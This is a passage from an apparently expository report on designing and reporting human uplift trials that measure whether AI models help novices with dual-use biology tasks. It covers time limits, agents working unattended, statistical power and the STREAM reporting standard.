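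A trial can legitimately study that last group, but researchers should say that they are doing so. Mouton and colleagues' four scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company preparing the ground for another country's conventional campaign. The company would presumably have a deadline, but the cult might not. If each scenario had given a deadline or stated that there was none, the 80 hours would have represented more than the time participants could spare.

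### Why three teams gave different advice

OpenAI suggested exploring ways to give participants more time, and Hong and colleagues suggested longer trials. RAND's team proposed cutting participants' hours by supplying baseline information at the start. The advice differs because each team was reacting to its own trial's main weakness.

Security rules set the time limit in OpenAI's study, and OpenAI argued that a longer one would be more realistic. Most participants finished early, however, so they would also have needed a reason to use the extra hours.

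Hong and colleagues had too few successes. If participants in the internet-only arm had kept completing the core sequence at their average rate over the eight weeks, they would have needed about 24 weeks, or nearly 500 hours each, to reach the 19% that the researchers had planned for. This is a rough estimate of how much longer the trial might have needed to be. The true figure is probably lower, because the tasks opened in stages and nobody could have completed the sequence in the first few weeks. Getting enough successes with easier tasks would have taken much less time.

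RAND had too few teams to average out the differences between them, and hours spent on groundwork reduce the number of teams a budget can pay for. If a briefing pack replaced 30 of each member's 80 hours, the same budget would pay for 1.6 times as many teams, and the smallest difference the trial could detect would fall from about 1.0 point to about 0.8. This gain is modest, and the briefing pack would also have a less obvious drawback.

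A briefing pack could leave less room for uplift, because groundwork may be where AI helps most. Zhang and colleagues suspect the key paper had this effect in their long virology task. A pack would suit a trial of people who already have the basic literature, but in a trial of novices starting from nothing it would remove part of what the researchers want to measure. A safer way to save hours is to give the pack to a random half of each arm, which also shows how much of the uplift comes from finding sources.

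### What other trials allowed

Most other trials have been short. *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the earliest exercises, a class at MIT with no control group. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) report trials with control groups. The table also includes two 2026 trials from earlier sections, one for the Beam model and one by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. Blank cells mark unknown values.

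| Trial | Time limit | Team size | Internet-only arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT class, 2023 | 1 hour | | No |
| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | 6 hours per scenario | 2 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Up to 2 days | | Yes |
| Amazon and Nemesys Insights, 2026 | 1 day, or 2 days with a revision | | Yes, on the first day |
| Beam, 2026 | 5 hours | | No |

A limit given in days is hard to compare with one given in hours, because two days could mean 16 hours at a desk or considerably more for someone who works into the night. Anthropic also ran a trial for Claude 3.7, and Zhang and colleagues describe both of its trials as sustained tests of novices that found notable uplift. They describe earlier uplift studies in general as very small (8 to 10 participants, for example) and shorter than their own. Hong and colleagues found only a few earlier laboratory trials, and each was short, limited to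 ten people or fewer, or both.

AI companies' release schedules help explain why. McCaslin and colleagues note that AI's effect on learning a skill may be very different over days than over weeks or months, but that long studies may not be feasible before a model's release. They add that in some past releases, safety teams had only hours or days to consider the test results. An eight-week trial won't fit into such a schedule. A company could run a short trial before release and a long one afterwards, but the long trial could then inform only decisions about safeguards and the next model.

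### When the AI works unattended

These limits are all based on the assumption that an hour of a participant's time is roughly an hour of work. This isn't true when a participant can give an AI a task and leave it working for minutes or hours.

Suppose a hypothetical tool takes 40 minutes to run, and a participant in a five-hour session spends 5 minutes writing each request and 15 minutes checking each result.

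| How the participant uses the tool | Runs | Participant's time on requests and checking | Time the AI spends working |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at a time, waiting for each | 5 | 1 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min |
| One run an hour, with other work in between | 5 | 1 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min |
| As many overlapping runs as the participant can check | 15 | 5 h | 10 h |

All three people used their full five hours. The first spent 3 hours and 20 minutes waiting, the second spent that time on their own research, and the third got ten hours of machine work done in a five-hour session. Reporting only the five hours would hide these differences.

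The third case also shows that a limit on tool use works like a second time limit. Zhang and colleagues advised participants to use Gemini Deep Research judiciously and limited them to one request an hour, which allowed at most two requests on a 90-minute question and about 13 on the 13-hour task. Some of the rise in AI-assisted scores over the hours might come from the additional requests, although participants could make their first request at the start.

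Two details of their procedure make this hard to check. Their platform logged every request to the ordinary chatbots but not requests to Deep Research, for which participants handed in the finished reports. Participants also paused their timers during breaks, so if someone requested a report and then went to lunch, the time the AI spent working during lunch wasn't counted. A few such breaks wouldn't matter much, but with a tool that runs for hours, this rule could leave most of its working time uncounted.

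The number of days a trial takes also matters more with AI agents. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants lost access to their AI models when the day's session ended. With an agent, a participant in the morning group could leave a job running at noon and collect the results at 8 am the next day. Spreading 20 working hours over five days would then give the AI-assisted arm alone four nights of machine work, compared with one night if the same hours were spread over two days.

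Researchers have to decide whether to let participants leave several AI jobs running unattended, and the answer depends on whom the trial represents. A real attacker can run as many jobs as they can pay for, so a strict cap will probably understate uplift. Without a cap, however, the trial partly measures how much machine time the researchers were willing to buy. One option is to split the AI-assisted arm at random, letting one half run a single job at a time and the other half run several overnight. The difference between the halves would show how much of the uplift comes from unattended work.

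A trial needs to record how long the AI worked, as well as the hours participants worked and the elapsed time. Elapsed time matters most for someone worried about detection, and hours worked for someone with a job and a few free evenings.

### Three ways to spend 600 hours

Researchers with 600 person-hours per arm could recruit 120 people for 5 hours each, 15 people for 40 hours, or 30 people for 20 hours with interim answers at hours 2, 5, 10 and 20.

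The number of people determines how small a lead the trial can detect. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and each arm has n people, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a lead of

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

at the usual significance threshold. On a ten-point scale with σ = 2, that is 0.7 points for 120 people, 1.4 for 30 and 2.0 for 15.

The size of the lead depends on how AI helps. In the first invented case, both arms have a plateau of 8 points, and AI shortens the pace from 10 hours to 5. In the second, both arms have a pace of 10 hours, and AI raises the plateau from 5 points to 8.

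| | 120 people, 5 hours | 30 people, 20 hours | 15 people, 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest lead the trial can reliably detect | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Lead if AI only makes people faster | 1.9 | 1.2, 1.9, 1.9, 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lead if AI raises the plateau | 1.2 | 0.5, 1.2, 1.9, 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Answers to mark, both arms | 240 | 240 | 30 |

The large, short trial detects the AI's help in both cases but can't distinguish between them. It is a good design for a company that wants to know quickly whether a new model helps at all, as long as five hours is enough for people without AI to score some points. It also exposes 240 people to sensitive material.

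The small, long trial best represents the patient attacker. It would very probably detect the higher plateau, but it would find no difference if AI only saved time. Its weakness is that each person has a large effect on the result. One unusually gifted participant who scores 9 instead of 3 raises the average of 15 people by 0.4 points, compared with 0.05 points in a group of 120. If someone leaves halfway through, the trial loses a fifteenth of an arm. Using teams makes this worse, because the same 600 hours would cover only five teams of three. If team scores varied as much as individual scores, the trial could reliably detect only a lead of about 3.5 points or more.

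The middle design can distinguish the two kinds of help, because the AI group's lead shrinks after hour 10 if AI only makes people faster and keeps growing if AI raises the plateau. Between hours 5 and 20, the lead falls by about 1.0 point in the first case and rises by about 1.4 in the second. Comparing each person's later score with their earlier one removes much of the variation between people. If scores at the two times have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the change in lead is about 0.4 points, so the two cases are about six standard errors apart. A single measurement at hour 20 would probably not detect the speed advantage.

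Collecting four interim answers interrupts people and creates four chances for a significant difference to appear by luck. The researchers should therefore decide in advance which hour's answers will determine the main result. Markers should see the answers in random order, without knowing the hour or the arm, since they might otherwise expect later answers to be better.

The middle design is the best of the three for written tasks when it is unclear how quickly people will work. The short trial is suitable only if there is evidence that people can make progress in five hours, and the long one only if there is reason to expect a very large effect. None of the three would suit laboratory skills, where people in the Active Site trial spent 156 hours and mostly failed to finish.

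### What a report should say about time

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is mainly for tests given to AI models alone. It states that its first version does not cover everything a report on an uplift study may need, and it gives preliminary guidance for such studies in an appendix. The guidance lists time among the common limitations that researchers should flag. Its specific recommendations cover the choice of task, the participants, safeguards against cheating, and the AI tools and training, but they do not include reporting the hours worked.

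The template for ordinary tests covers how much time researchers gave human experts on the same test, and any rewards for good performance. A report of an uplift trial needs more detail, because most of the problems with time come from what people did within the limit. The table lists what a reader would need, how far STREAM covers it, and which of the four main trials provides an example.

| What to report | Does STREAM ask for it? | Example |
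|---|---|---|
| Time limit for each person and each task | Yes, for human experts in ordinary tests | Zhang and colleagues, by task set |
| Time used in each arm, and how many people reached the limit | No | OpenAI in part, by level of expertise |
| Number and length of sessions, and calendar span | No | Hong and colleagues |
| Hours worked by each team member | No | None; Mouton and colleagues give only the cap |
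| Rules for stopping early | No | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pay and bonuses | Yes, for human experts in ordinary tests | Zhang and colleagues |
| Interim answers, and the hour that decides the main result | Only in general, through advance registration | Zhang and colleagues, for the answers |
| Cut-off for completion times, and the treatment of people who left | Only through the clinical guidelines it recommends | Hong and colleagues |
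| Rules on work outside sessions | In part, as a safeguard against cheating | Hong and colleagues |
| Limits on AI tools, overlapping runs and unattended hours | In part, as a description of the tools | Zhang and colleagues, for the hourly limit |

The most important omission is the time participants used, which is also the easiest to fix, since most trials run on computers that can record it. Reports should give this time separately for each arm. OpenAI's median times combine people with and without GPT-4, so a reader can't tell from them whether one arm stopped sooner. A distribution would be more useful than a median, which doesn't show whether a group of people left after an hour.

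METR's trial with programmers showed that participants' guesses are a poor substitute for recorded times. Zhang and colleagues asked people to estimate how long a task would have taken them in the other arm, and plotted the answers beside the measured times. The comparison is useful for studying what people believe about AI, but not for measuring speed.

The clinical guidelines that STREAM recommends would cover part of what is missing. CONSORT, the standard for reporting medical trials, requires a full account of who dropped out and when, and Hong and colleagues followed it. They also registered their trial before it began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which arm. STREAM asks companies to state what results would have changed their conclusions, preferably in advance. For a trial with a time limit, that statement should include the hour at which the result has to appear.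 Finding no uplift at hour 5 is different from finding none at hour 40, and a company that picks the hour after seeing the scores could choose the more convenient result.

STREAM lets companies withhold sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, confirms them. That exception makes sense for the tasks and answers in dual-use biology, but not for the number of hours participants were given, which would not help an attacker.
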